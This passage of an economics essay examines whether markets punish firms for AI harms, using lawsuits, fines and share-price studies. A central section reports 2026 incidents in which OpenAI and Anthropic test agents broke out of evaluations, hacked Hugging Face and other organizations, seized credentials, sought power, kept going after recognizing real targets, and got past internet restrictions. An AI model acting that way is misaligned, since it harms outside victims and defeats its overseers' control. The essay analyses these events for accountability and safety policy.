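If the states are right, OpenAI fixed the extreme form of the fault within three days because it was easy to ridicule, but left a milder form in place because users enjoyed it. No court has yet ruled on the states' claims.

The states suing OpenAI are relying on consumer protection law, which *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) describes as the approach that won $942 million from Meta in New Mexico. This law protects buyers and users, but some of the states' demands go much further. According to Xinhua, they would restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also object to OpenAI's "cyberhacking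 agents". So users' complaints may give the states a way to raise concerns about dangers to people who have never used ChatGPT.

Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional companions, acted more slowly than OpenAI did after the April update. Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son that February. The company announced some safety measures at once, but it let minors keep having open-ended conversations with its characters until November 2025. By then it faced several more suits, and senators had proposed a ban on companion chatbots for minors. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and other families.

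Tesla's buyers, who have waited longest, sued in 2022, accusing the company of false promises about how well its cars would drive themselves. Tesla is now asking an appeals court to break up their class action on the grounds that nobody has proved that every buyer saw the disputed statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. Owners can see that their cars don't drive themselves, but Tesla could always say that the feature was coming, and buyers who have already paid thousands of dollars for it can't punish the company by declining to buy it.

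### Clearview: satisfied customers and fines that are hard to collect

Clearview AI copied billions of photographs of faces from websites and social media. Police officers can upload a picture of a suspect, and the software finds other pictures of the same person. The company gives its customers what they pay for. The people in the photographs are outsiders, so they can't punish the company by canceling a subscription, and most of them don't know they are in the database.

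*The New York Times* revealed the company's work in January 2020, and European regulators began to fine it two years later:

| Regulator | Fine |
|---|---|
| Italy (2022) | €20 million |
| Greece (2022) | €20 million |
| France (2022, with a further penalty in 2023) | €25.2 million |
| Netherlands (2024) | €30.5 million |
| **Total** | **€95.7 million** |

Britain added a £7.5 million fine against Clearview in 2022. A tribunal overturned it the next year because Clearview's customers were foreign police forces, which the tribunal held were outside the reach of British privacy law. A higher tribunal reversed that interpretation in October 2025.

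Clearview has no office in the European Union and disputes the regulators' authority over it. The privacy group noyb complained in October 2025 that the regulators had found no way to enforce their fines and bans. India had a similar problem with Union Carbide, most of whose money was in America. The Dutch regulator said it was investigating whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible. That might work better, since penalties could be enforced against directors who travel to the EU.

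American victims won a settlement because Illinois lets people sue over the use of their faces without permission. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the settlement, which a federal judge approved in March 2025, gives the victims a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at an earlier valuation. They will therefore receive more if Clearview sells more searches of their faces.

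### Cruise: a harm to an outsider that closed the company

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

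California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented what happened. Cruise staff had met officials the day after the crash. Lawyers the company later hired to investigate found that the staff had tried to play the full video, but their internet connection kept failing and they never mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide and recalled the software in all 950 vehicles. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it laid off about a quarter of its employees in December.

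Cruise's legal penalties were small. It paid $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency, $500,000 to end a criminal case over a false report, and $112,500 to a California commission, about $2.1 million in all. It also reportedly paid the victim at least $8 million. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis after putting more than $10 billion into the business.

The Cruise case seriously weakens the idea that firms lose little by hurting outsiders, because the owner's decision to withdraw cost Cruise far more than all the fines combined. The withdrawal counts as market discipline because an owner is an investor.

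Still, General Motors' decision came 14 months after the crash, and Cruise had been unable to carry paying passengers without a driver since the DMV's order. General Motors cited the time and money a robotaxi business would need in an increasingly competitive market. Losing the permit had given competitors a year's head start. As with Volkswagen's diesels, regulators acted first, so we can't know whether passengers would have abandoned Cruise.

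Hiding the dragging also hurt Cruise. It could run driverless cars only while California's officials trusted its reports, much as a company that sells shares depends on investors who trust its accounts. If Cruise had described the dragging on the first day, it might have lost much less.

Three years later, the same agency acted even faster against Waymo, Cruise's more cautious competitor. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on a different freeway. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo said the incidents near the construction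 site involved no collisions or injuries.

The ban lasts until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the company's second freeway halt in the state that year. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, where California has no authority. It may have done so out of concern for passengers, who were also at risk, or about what other states' regulators might do.

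### Outsiders who needed a jury, a copyright or a scandal

In 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on went through a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour while its driver reached for his phone. It hit a parked car, killing a 22-year-old bystander, Naibel Benavides Leon, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a Miami jury held Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元* (2026). Tesla has not yet exhausted its appeals.

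In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argue that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. The lower limit would reduce Tesla's bill to about $172 million. (Florida's James Uthmeier, who led the request, had sued OpenAI five weeks earlier.)

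Authors did better against Anthropic. In 2021 and 2022, the company downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. In June 2025, a federal judge ruled that training AI models on books was lawful, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 works.

The authors did not have to prove lost sales, because American copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement. For 480,000 works, the maximum is $72 billion. Volkswagen similarly faced a penalty for every car. Anthropic's investors seemed unworried by the authors' claim, which was a year old when the company announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. The settlement became public three days later, and its $1.5 billion was less than 1% of that valuation.

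Investors were just as calm about xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and owned the social network X. From late December 2025, people used Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women, and sometimes children, into sexualized images, often in public replies on X. On January 6, while the story was in the news worldwide, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. On January 9, it restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, which meant charging for the tool that had caused the harm. It announced tighter limits the following week, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and Britain had opened an inquiry.

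IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that Grok was still hosting such images despite the limits. In September, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), warned technology companies that they had weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Ofcom was still giving updates on its Grok investigation in October.

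### How well the pattern holds

Buyers and users got relief sooner than outsiders. The median delay in the table is about 10 months for buyers and users and about four years for outsiders, counting unresolved cases as the longest. But the market delivered less of that relief than the bad-product objection suggests. Customers, investors or the company itself acted first in only three of the eight cases (Bard, Deloitte and GPT-4o). The other five required a lawsuit.

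In the three quick cases, anyone could check the AI's answer against the facts or post it online for others to mock, which was not possible with a lonely teenager's months of private conversation.

Customers did not act first in any of the seven outsider cases, which fits the pattern better. Cruise, Waymo and Grok all faced legal consequences within about three weeks, while the Tesla verdict took six years. California could act quickly against Cruise and Waymo because they needed permits to operate their robotaxis, so the state could stop them without proving in court that they had injured anyone. A Tesla driver in Florida needed no such permit to turn on Autopilot, and the victims had to persuade a jury.

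Moving a few cases between the groups would change the medians substantially. One could also drop Bard from the table, since its error hurt only shareholders. That would raise the median for buyers and users to 15 months.

### What happens to share prices

Google's advertisement for Bard credited the James Webb telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Reuters reported the error on February 8, 2023, and shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 7.7% that day. The S&P 500 fell 1.1%, so if Alphabet normally moves one for one with the market, the abnormal return was about −6.6%.

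But the mistake is unlikely to explain all of the fall. Microsoft had unveiled a chatbot for its search engine the day before, and Google held a disappointing event in Paris on the day of the fall. Investors may have been judging whether Google would lose the race for AI search, and taken the mistake about the telescope as one sign that it would.

Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied a larger sample of 120 AI service failures at listed companies and found that share prices also fell on average. They fell more for small firms than for large ones, and more after recent failures than after earlier ones. Accuracy failures had the largest effect, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures.

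That order is roughly what we would expect from the difference between buyers and outsiders. An inaccurate answer usually hurts the person who asked for it, while an unfair hiring system hurts applicants, who never chose the software. The match is loose, though, because safety failures injure passengers as well as pedestrians, and a bank can lose its own customers over an unfair lending system.

The 2024 study *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* found a much bigger effect, an average abnormal return of −21.04% after AI incidents at American financial firms, but it deserves little weight because it covered only five firms. If one firm had lost 80% of its value for whatever reason, the other four would need to have lost only about 6% on average to produce that result.

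Investors may also lower a share's price before anything goes wrong. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) sorted American companies outside the technology industry by their earlier environmental, social and governance ratings. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the worst-rated fifth lost 2.9% relative to the market, and the best-rated fifth gained about 1%. The gap was wider among companies more exposed to AI, and data privacy and security mattered most.

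So investors do seem to charge careless companies for the risk of an AI disaster. However, analysts did not revise their earnings forecasts differently for the two groups, which suggests that nobody was predicting lost customers. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors wanted a higher return for bearing the risk of a rare, large loss. Investors did earn a higher return. Among companies with high exposure to AI, a bet on the worst-rated and against the best-rated returned about 55% over 2023 and 2024, so a manager who had ignored the initial fall would have had little reason to regret it by then.

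Event studies have a particular problem with AI news, which can also move competitors' shares. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026) explain in *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* that the usual method predicts a share's movement from its industry as well as from the whole market. Suppose one company's chatbot does something alarming, its shares fall 5%, and its competitors' shares fall 3% because investors expect new rules for everyone. Measured against the industry, the company lost only 2%. If investors instead expect customers to switch to those competitors, the competitors' shares rise and the method exaggerates the company's loss.

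Sometimes an AI failure lowers the share price of the company it harms, not the company that made the AI. In May 2023, someone reportedly used a language model made by Baidu to write a false article about iFlytek, another Chinese technology company. iFlytek's shares dropped sharply, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Article Causes iFlytek Stock Crash* (2023). An event study of that day would show a large loss borne entirely by iFlytek, the victim.

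### Thousands of less famous failures

The fifteen cases are in the table because journalists wrote about them, and famous cases may be unusual. Journalists don't report on a customer who quietly drops a bad AI product, or an outsider who never learns why an algorithm rejected their application.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares a much larger sample, 9,001 AI incidents, with what the companies involved had told investors. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. A harm to outsiders therefore belongs in a company's filings only if it could cost the company money.

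Among 1,901 incidents for which the company had made filings both before and after the event, those filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet's filings covered the first type of risk before and after the event but never mentioned the second.

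Companies warned in advance of 62% of system failures and 1% of harms to society. They might mention system failures more often because they mention more risks of that kind in general. To test this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents a thousand times. By chance alone, companies would have warned in advance of about 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to society.

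This supports the idea that companies expect little financial trouble from harms spread over the public. It is weaker evidence about outsiders in general, because a car that hits a pedestrian also counts as a system failure. The difference is smaller but still large when incidents are grouped by victim. Filings omitted 41% of harms to individuals or organizations, 53% of harms to groups and 78% of harms to society. The study measures what companies wrote, not what they lost, so some of the omitted harms may have been expensive.

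Mondaq's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* reports that 38% of S&P 500 companies now mention reputational damage from AI, more than mention any other AI risk. But when Allmendinger and colleagues mention companies that changed their products after an incident, including Cruise, they attribute the changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

Many of the most important AI companies are missing from this evidence. In 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents, no company that files with the American securities regulator made or used the system. OpenAI, which the study excludes as a private company, had more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. A private company has no daily share price, so an event study can't measure its losses.

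Fast growth makes lost customers hard to see even in a company's own figures. OpenAI's valuation rose from about $17 billion at ChatGPT's launch to over $850 billion in 2026, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Suppose a chatbot starts the year with 500 million users, and a scandal drives away 25 million while 200 million new people join. The company reports 675 million users, up 35%, even though it lost 5% of its original users to the scandal. After BP's oil spill, economists could compare its gas stations with others, but usually only a chatbot's maker has the records needed for a similar comparison.

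## The AI agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI did not intend this, and Hugging Face was not using the agents. The damage was small, but this is the closest real case so far to the harm Carlsmith worries about.

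### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

The agents were taking a test of hacking skill and, according to OpenAI (2026), broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), dates the break-in to July 11. Over the following days the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data and credentials for its messaging system. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped them, and the company announced the intrusion on July 16.

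OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own test until July 20, a day after an alert about unusual activity inside its network led it to investigate. It told Hugging Face and disclosed its part on July 21.

That disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three unnamed organizations.

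| Victim | AI system | Known damage | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Mainly an unreleased OpenAI model | Some private data and credentials taken | Hugging Face |
| First organization | Claude Opus 4.7 | Credentials taken, and access gained to a database with several hundred rows of data | Anthropic |
| Second organization, a security company | Claude Mythos 5 | Credentials taken and used to reach more of its systems | Anthropic |
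| Third organization | An unreleased Anthropic model | One application broken into | Anthropic |

Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, about three months before it found them. It managed to reach two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. Hugging Face noticed the harm but needed OpenAI to trace it, and Anthropic's victims might never have known they were harmed. As with DuPont's water samples, the company that caused the harm had the evidence.

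Meta and Google later made similar disclosures, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), and OpenAI's agents also turned out to have entered Australian government websites.

OpenAI calls its agents' behavior misaligned. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and credentials that might help the group. This fits the definition of power-seeking fairly well, though the goal was only to pass a test, and the break-in did not raise any agent's score. Other agents refused to take part, and some wrote in their reasoning that taking part would be unethical.

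Anthropic's incidents are weaker examples. Because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, Anthropic had mistakenly told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. It therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. But Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that the target was real and continued anyway. The newest of the three models stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

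### A harm that came before any sale

OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage, but the model still broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI locked it away afterward. LeCun's answer to the worry about unsafe AI was that "we won't deploy them", but nobody had decided to deploy these agents. They were still deployed in Carlsmith's sense, since they had gained influence outside testing. No customer could have prevented this by refusing to buy.

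The test also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI had built for its customers. In similar tests it ran later, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its test models did. Both companies sensibly left these safeguards off to measure everything a model could do. But the result resembles DuPont's 1984 memo, which set a safe exposure limit for employees but not for neighbors.

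OpenAI could have monitored its models while still measuring their full ability. It found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. One of its teams had seen some of the behavior in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what it meant.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. For a company that spends $500 million a year on such computing, that is about $100 million. This amount is *S* in the formula for skipping a safety measure, and a company that expected to pay nothing to outsiders would be tempted to save it by not monitoring.

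However, the formula leaves out harm to the company itself. OpenAI's agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, so the company had reason to want better monitoring even if it cared nothing about Hugging Face.

### A victim that did not sue

Hugging Face was unusually well placed to demand payment. It knew who had broken in, OpenAI had admitted it, and both companies were American. Yet its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he would not sue, at least for now, according to PCWPlus' *Nem perelné az OpenAI-t a Hugging Face, de kártérítés szeretne*. He told reporters he saw no malicious intent.

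Instead of suing, Delangue asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power for researchers to build defenses (TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026)). This was the kind of bargain Coase described, except that Delangue had given up his main threat. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by July 27 (Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026)). It published a technical report on the incident a month later.

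Delangue may have had business reasons for restraint. He thanked OpenAI for working with his company "on this and other topics", so Hugging Face was not a complete outsider. The breach also did not ruin his company. On September 3, he and Nvidia's chief executive discussed on television a deal for Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, according to CNBC's *Nvidia Founder & CEO Jensen Huang and Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue* (2026).

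### The lawsuit and California's rule on autonomous AI

On September 29, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco, in Hugging Face's place. LASST accuses the company of breaking California's laws against hacking and unfair business practices. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes LASST's complaint about OpenAI's "insistence on externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", which is close to how an economist would describe an externality.

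The group is asking for a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission, and is not seeking damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

LASST relies partly on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which legislators passed in 2025 as AB 316. Under this section, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If a delivery robot damages a greenhouse while taking a shortcut, for example, its maker can't use the defense that the robot chose the route. The maker can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the accident, or that someone else was partly to blame. Air Canada tried a similar defense to the one California bans when it argued that its chatbot was responsible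 for its own actions.

The section removes an excuse but does not make a company liable for everything its AI does. LASST still has to show that OpenAI broke a law, and its hacking claim depends on the allegation that employees or officers caused the break-in knowingly or through willful blindness. OpenAI's admission about late May helps that argument, but a team that notices odd behavior in a test may not know that the agents will attack another company.

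LASST must also show that it was itself injured. It says it had to divert staff and money to respond to the hack, but that injury is much less direct than Hugging Face's. The groups that challenged the asbestos ban lost because none could show a proper injury. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic also regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

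### What officials did

Criminal prosecution looked unlikely by late September. The FBI had announced no investigation, and its director, Kash Patel, suggested that it would pursue only people who create a model to commit a crime, according to ABC News. That would exclude OpenAI and Anthropic. Attorney General Todd Blanche was less definite and said the Justice Department would investigate anyone in AI who broke criminal law. Senator Josh Hawley opened a congressional inquiry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said AI companies were asking to be exempted from liability, and he opposed the idea.

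Florida's attorney general had already sued OpenAI over harm to users. On September 28, according to Lotz, he asked a court to temporarily stop the company from developing its technology. Such an order would protect outsiders as well as users.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $50 billion, the limit would be $1.5 billion. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover break-ins by unreleased models.

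### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI acted long before any official could force it to. It stopped the tests involved and suspended other research in which its models could run code or reach the internet. On August 18 it announced that it had also paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Under its new monitoring rules, staff who receive the most serious kind of alert have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

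OpenAI also isolated its riskier work more strictly from the internet and began to require stronger evidence throughout training that its models behave as intended. It says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown. Two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behavior and published their own report on August 26.

Anthropic had stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the day its review began. But it said its safeguards made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

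After OpenAI's first round of improvements, an agent in a training run still got past the company's internet restrictions in September and reached a public chatbot, according to *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026). OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models, and on September 28 it delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior.

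### Whether customers, investors or staff reacted

There is no sign that customers left OpenAI in large numbers over the break-in. Less than two months after the disclosure, so many people were using its new Astra model that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Some customers may still have left, but the arrival of new ones would have made this hard to see.

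OpenAI's total revenue doesn't show how customers reacted to the break-ins, because it also depends on competitors' new models, the lawsuits over harm to users and the limit on new subscriptions. Investors' reactions are just as hard to see, because OpenAI's shares are not listed.

Employees are the counterparties most likely to have applied some pressure. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause with staff after resignations and public warnings from former researchers. An AI company depends heavily on a small number of researchers who could easily find other jobs, so their threats to leave should influence its decisions. However, it is unclear how many resigned over safety, and the first pause came before Altman's meeting with staff.

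### Two ways to read the response

OpenAI's response could be a success for market discipline. In the earlier table of AI failures, outsiders typically waited about four years for a company to act, but OpenAI began to stop these tests eight days after the break-in. It then delayed its own research and a new product. Businesses that buy AI agents have good reason to care, because an agent that breaks into a stranger's servers might also break into its owner's. OpenAI may have expected customers to complain and acted before they did. Klein and Leffler's model is meant to work this way, and the effect would not show up in sales figures.

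The evidence fits other motives for OpenAI's pauses better than a fear of losing customers. OpenAI attributed its August pause to the incident itself and to early signs that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, and did not mention losing customers. It was also protecting its own network, and it faced worldwide news coverage because Hugging Face had already made the break-in public. By the September pause, Congress was investigating. Each of these would have given OpenAI a reason to act even if no customer had cared.

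Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence that a company will act without outside pressure, because Anthropic reported break-ins that the victims had missed. But it started looking for them only after OpenAI's announcement, when journalists and officials were likely to ask whether other companies had the same problem. By then, the earliest break-ins had gone unnoticed since April.

Fear of losing customers may still have influenced both companies. Their public statements would probably not reveal this, but internal emails might. DuPont's reasoning became public only because lawsuits forced it to hand over its files, and LASST's suit could force similar disclosure here.

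## How much of an AI catastrophe its developer would bear

The break-ins of 2026 did little damage, yet OpenAI stopped the tests within days. Unless a company counts most of the harm from an accident as its own loss, such care after a small accident doesn't imply that it would take far more care over one that could kill everyone.

Carlsmith doubts that a developer would bear much of the harm from an AI catastrophe. He compares releasing a risky AI system to emitting carbon, an externality that affects the whole world. The developer keeps the profit, and perhaps gains power and prestige, while the risk falls on all of humanity, including future generations. Releasing the system can therefore be in the developer's interest even if it is very bad for society.

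He also points out that carbon emissions are an imperfect comparison, because they do little harm to the people who decide on them, and do it slowly, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill the developer's own executives. But a single release might add only a little to the total risk, even if many releases by many companies add up to a catastrophe. And many people have knowingly risked death for power, glory, a cause or a scientific discovery, especially when they thought the danger was small and the prize large.

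### The cheap lawyer and the largest model yet

In *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace argues that even people who care about humanity's survival could knowingly use a dangerous AI, and she gives two examples.

In one example, a client can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. She believes the AI has bad motives and that giving work to such systems is gradually taking power away from humanity. But her own choice makes almost no difference to that, so she isn't willing to pay another $9,900 for the human.

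Suppose that each case given to an AI lawyer adds one in a trillion to the chance that everyone dies, and that each of the world's eight billion people values their own life at $10 million. The client's own expected loss is a thousandth of a cent, but the total across everyone is $80,000, about eight times what she saves by using the AI lawyer.

Grace's other example is a person who must decide whether to deploy the largest AI model so far or try to call the project off. He thinks models will become a threat to humanity at some size, but sees only a 1% chance that this is the one. He values humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as his career. Even at ten times, a 1% chance of losing that future would matter to him only as much as losing a tenth of his career, and he would lose more than that by calling off the project. To give up half his career over a 1% risk, he would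 have to value humanity's future at 50 times his career.

Grace expects such choices to be common, partly because the catastrophe might come decades after the decision, and the client would have her $9,900 and the developer his career until then.

### Ten billion dollars against 800 trillion

Suppose that releasing an AI system would earn its developer $50 billion and add a 1% chance of killing everyone. The developer is worth $1 trillion, and 1,000 people have some say in the decision. Everyone, including those 1,000, values their own life at $10 million.

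| Who loses | What they could lose | Expected loss at a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 decision-makers | $10 billion | $100 million |
| The firm's shareholders | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
| Eight billion people | $80,000 trillion | $800 trillion |

The firm and its decision-makers expect to lose $10.1 billion and gain $50 billion, so they go ahead. They would go ahead at any risk of catastrophe up to about 5%. If the $50 billion were the only benefit, society should accept a risk of no more than about one in 1.6 million.

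That comparison is a little unfair to the developer, because its customers benefit too. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators keep about 2.2% of the value of their innovations. If so, a system that earns its developer $50 billion is worth about $2.3 trillion to society, and society should accept a risk of up to about one in 35,000. The maximum risk the firm would accept is still more than 1,700 times as high.

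The $800 trillion figure is too large to take literally, because it is several times what the world produces in a year and people could not pay that much to avoid the risk. It values each life at $10 million, based on studies of small risks in rich countries. For example, if workers want $1,000 more a year to accept an extra one-in-10,000 chance of dying, they value a life at $10 million. Nobody has done such a study for extinction. Even at $1 million per life, the public's expected loss would be $80 trillion, almost 8,000 times the private loss. These figures leave out everyone who would have been born later.

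The larger the disaster, the smaller the share of the harm its developer can bear. A $1 trillion firm could pay in full for an accident that did $10 billion of damage. If its AI killed a million people, the harm would be $10 trillion, at $10 million per life, and the firm could lose at most a tenth of that. If its AI killed everyone, the firm's entire value would be 1/80,000 of the harm.

Even the $10 billion estimate for shareholders is too high, because it assumes that they treat extinction like any other risk to their investment. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). An investor who fears that Anthropic will lose a lawsuit can buy another company's shares, but switching doesn't help an investor who fears extinction,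 because those shares would be worthless too. Anthropic's share price may therefore hardly react to the risk of extinction.

### If a rival would do it anyway

The private loss shrinks further if the developer expects somebody else to take the same risk. Let *r* be the risk from its system, and *q* the chance that a rival would release an equally dangerous one in its place. By holding back, the developer reduces the risk by only

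*r*(1 − *q*).

If *r* is 1% and *q* is 90%, holding back lowers everyone's risk by only 0.1 percentage points. The developer still faces the full risk, but only a tenth of it depends on its decision to hold back or not.

| Chance that a rival would release instead | Private loss from going ahead at a 1% risk | Highest risk at which going ahead still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.1 billion | 5% |
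| 50% | $5.05 billion | 10% |
| 90% | $1.01 billion | 50% |
| 99% | $0.1 billion | Any risk |

This reasoning is sound only if one release replaces the other. If ten companies each release a system with an independent 1% risk, the total risk is about 9.6%, and each company adds about 0.9 percentage points to it.

A developer that trusts itself more than its rivals can even see a dangerous release as a public service, though the release may raise the total risk. Suppose it puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% from its own system and 3% from a rival's. If it holds back and there is a 90% chance that the rival releases instead, the risk is 2.7%. If it releases and the rival doesn't, the risk is 1%. But the rival may release too, perhaps sooner because it now has to catch up, and the total risk is then about 4%.

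Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a gentler version of this argument, which he calls a "race to the top". He says a company can raise standards across the industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. He was replying to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who had complained, among other things, that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the exchange. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed steps that had cost the company money, such as strict safeguards against biological weapons and support for a California safety law when regulation was unpopular. A firm that considered only the private column of the table would have avoided at least some of those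 costs.

Still, Anthropic dropped the commitment that the arithmetic makes least attractive. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) interprets the company's share filing to mean that it will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton writes that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high".

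An agreement among all developers would reduce *q* to zero, but it would not by itself make them count the losses of the other eight billion people. At a 1% risk, five firms worth $1 trillion each would together expect to lose about $50 billion, while the public would expect to lose $800 trillion.

### Races, slow adoption and acceptable risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain ability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster if that team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is "enmity", or how much the team hates to lose.

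Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's ability, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can let it win and expect a score of (1 − *e*)*s*. Or the follower can cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, win the race and expect a score of about *s* − *Δ*. Cutting safety is not worthwhile as long as *s* − *Δ* is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, which means that

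*s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, the highest at which it still wins, or full safety if *Δ*/*e* is above 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.2, there is no risk of disaster. If enmity rises to 0.5, the leader's safety falls to 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, both teams lose everything in a disaster, so the model already includes the fear for oneself that Carlsmith describes. This fear makes the teams careful enough only if they don't much mind losing to each other. Adding teams can also increase the danger, and the danger grows when teams know more about one another's abilities.

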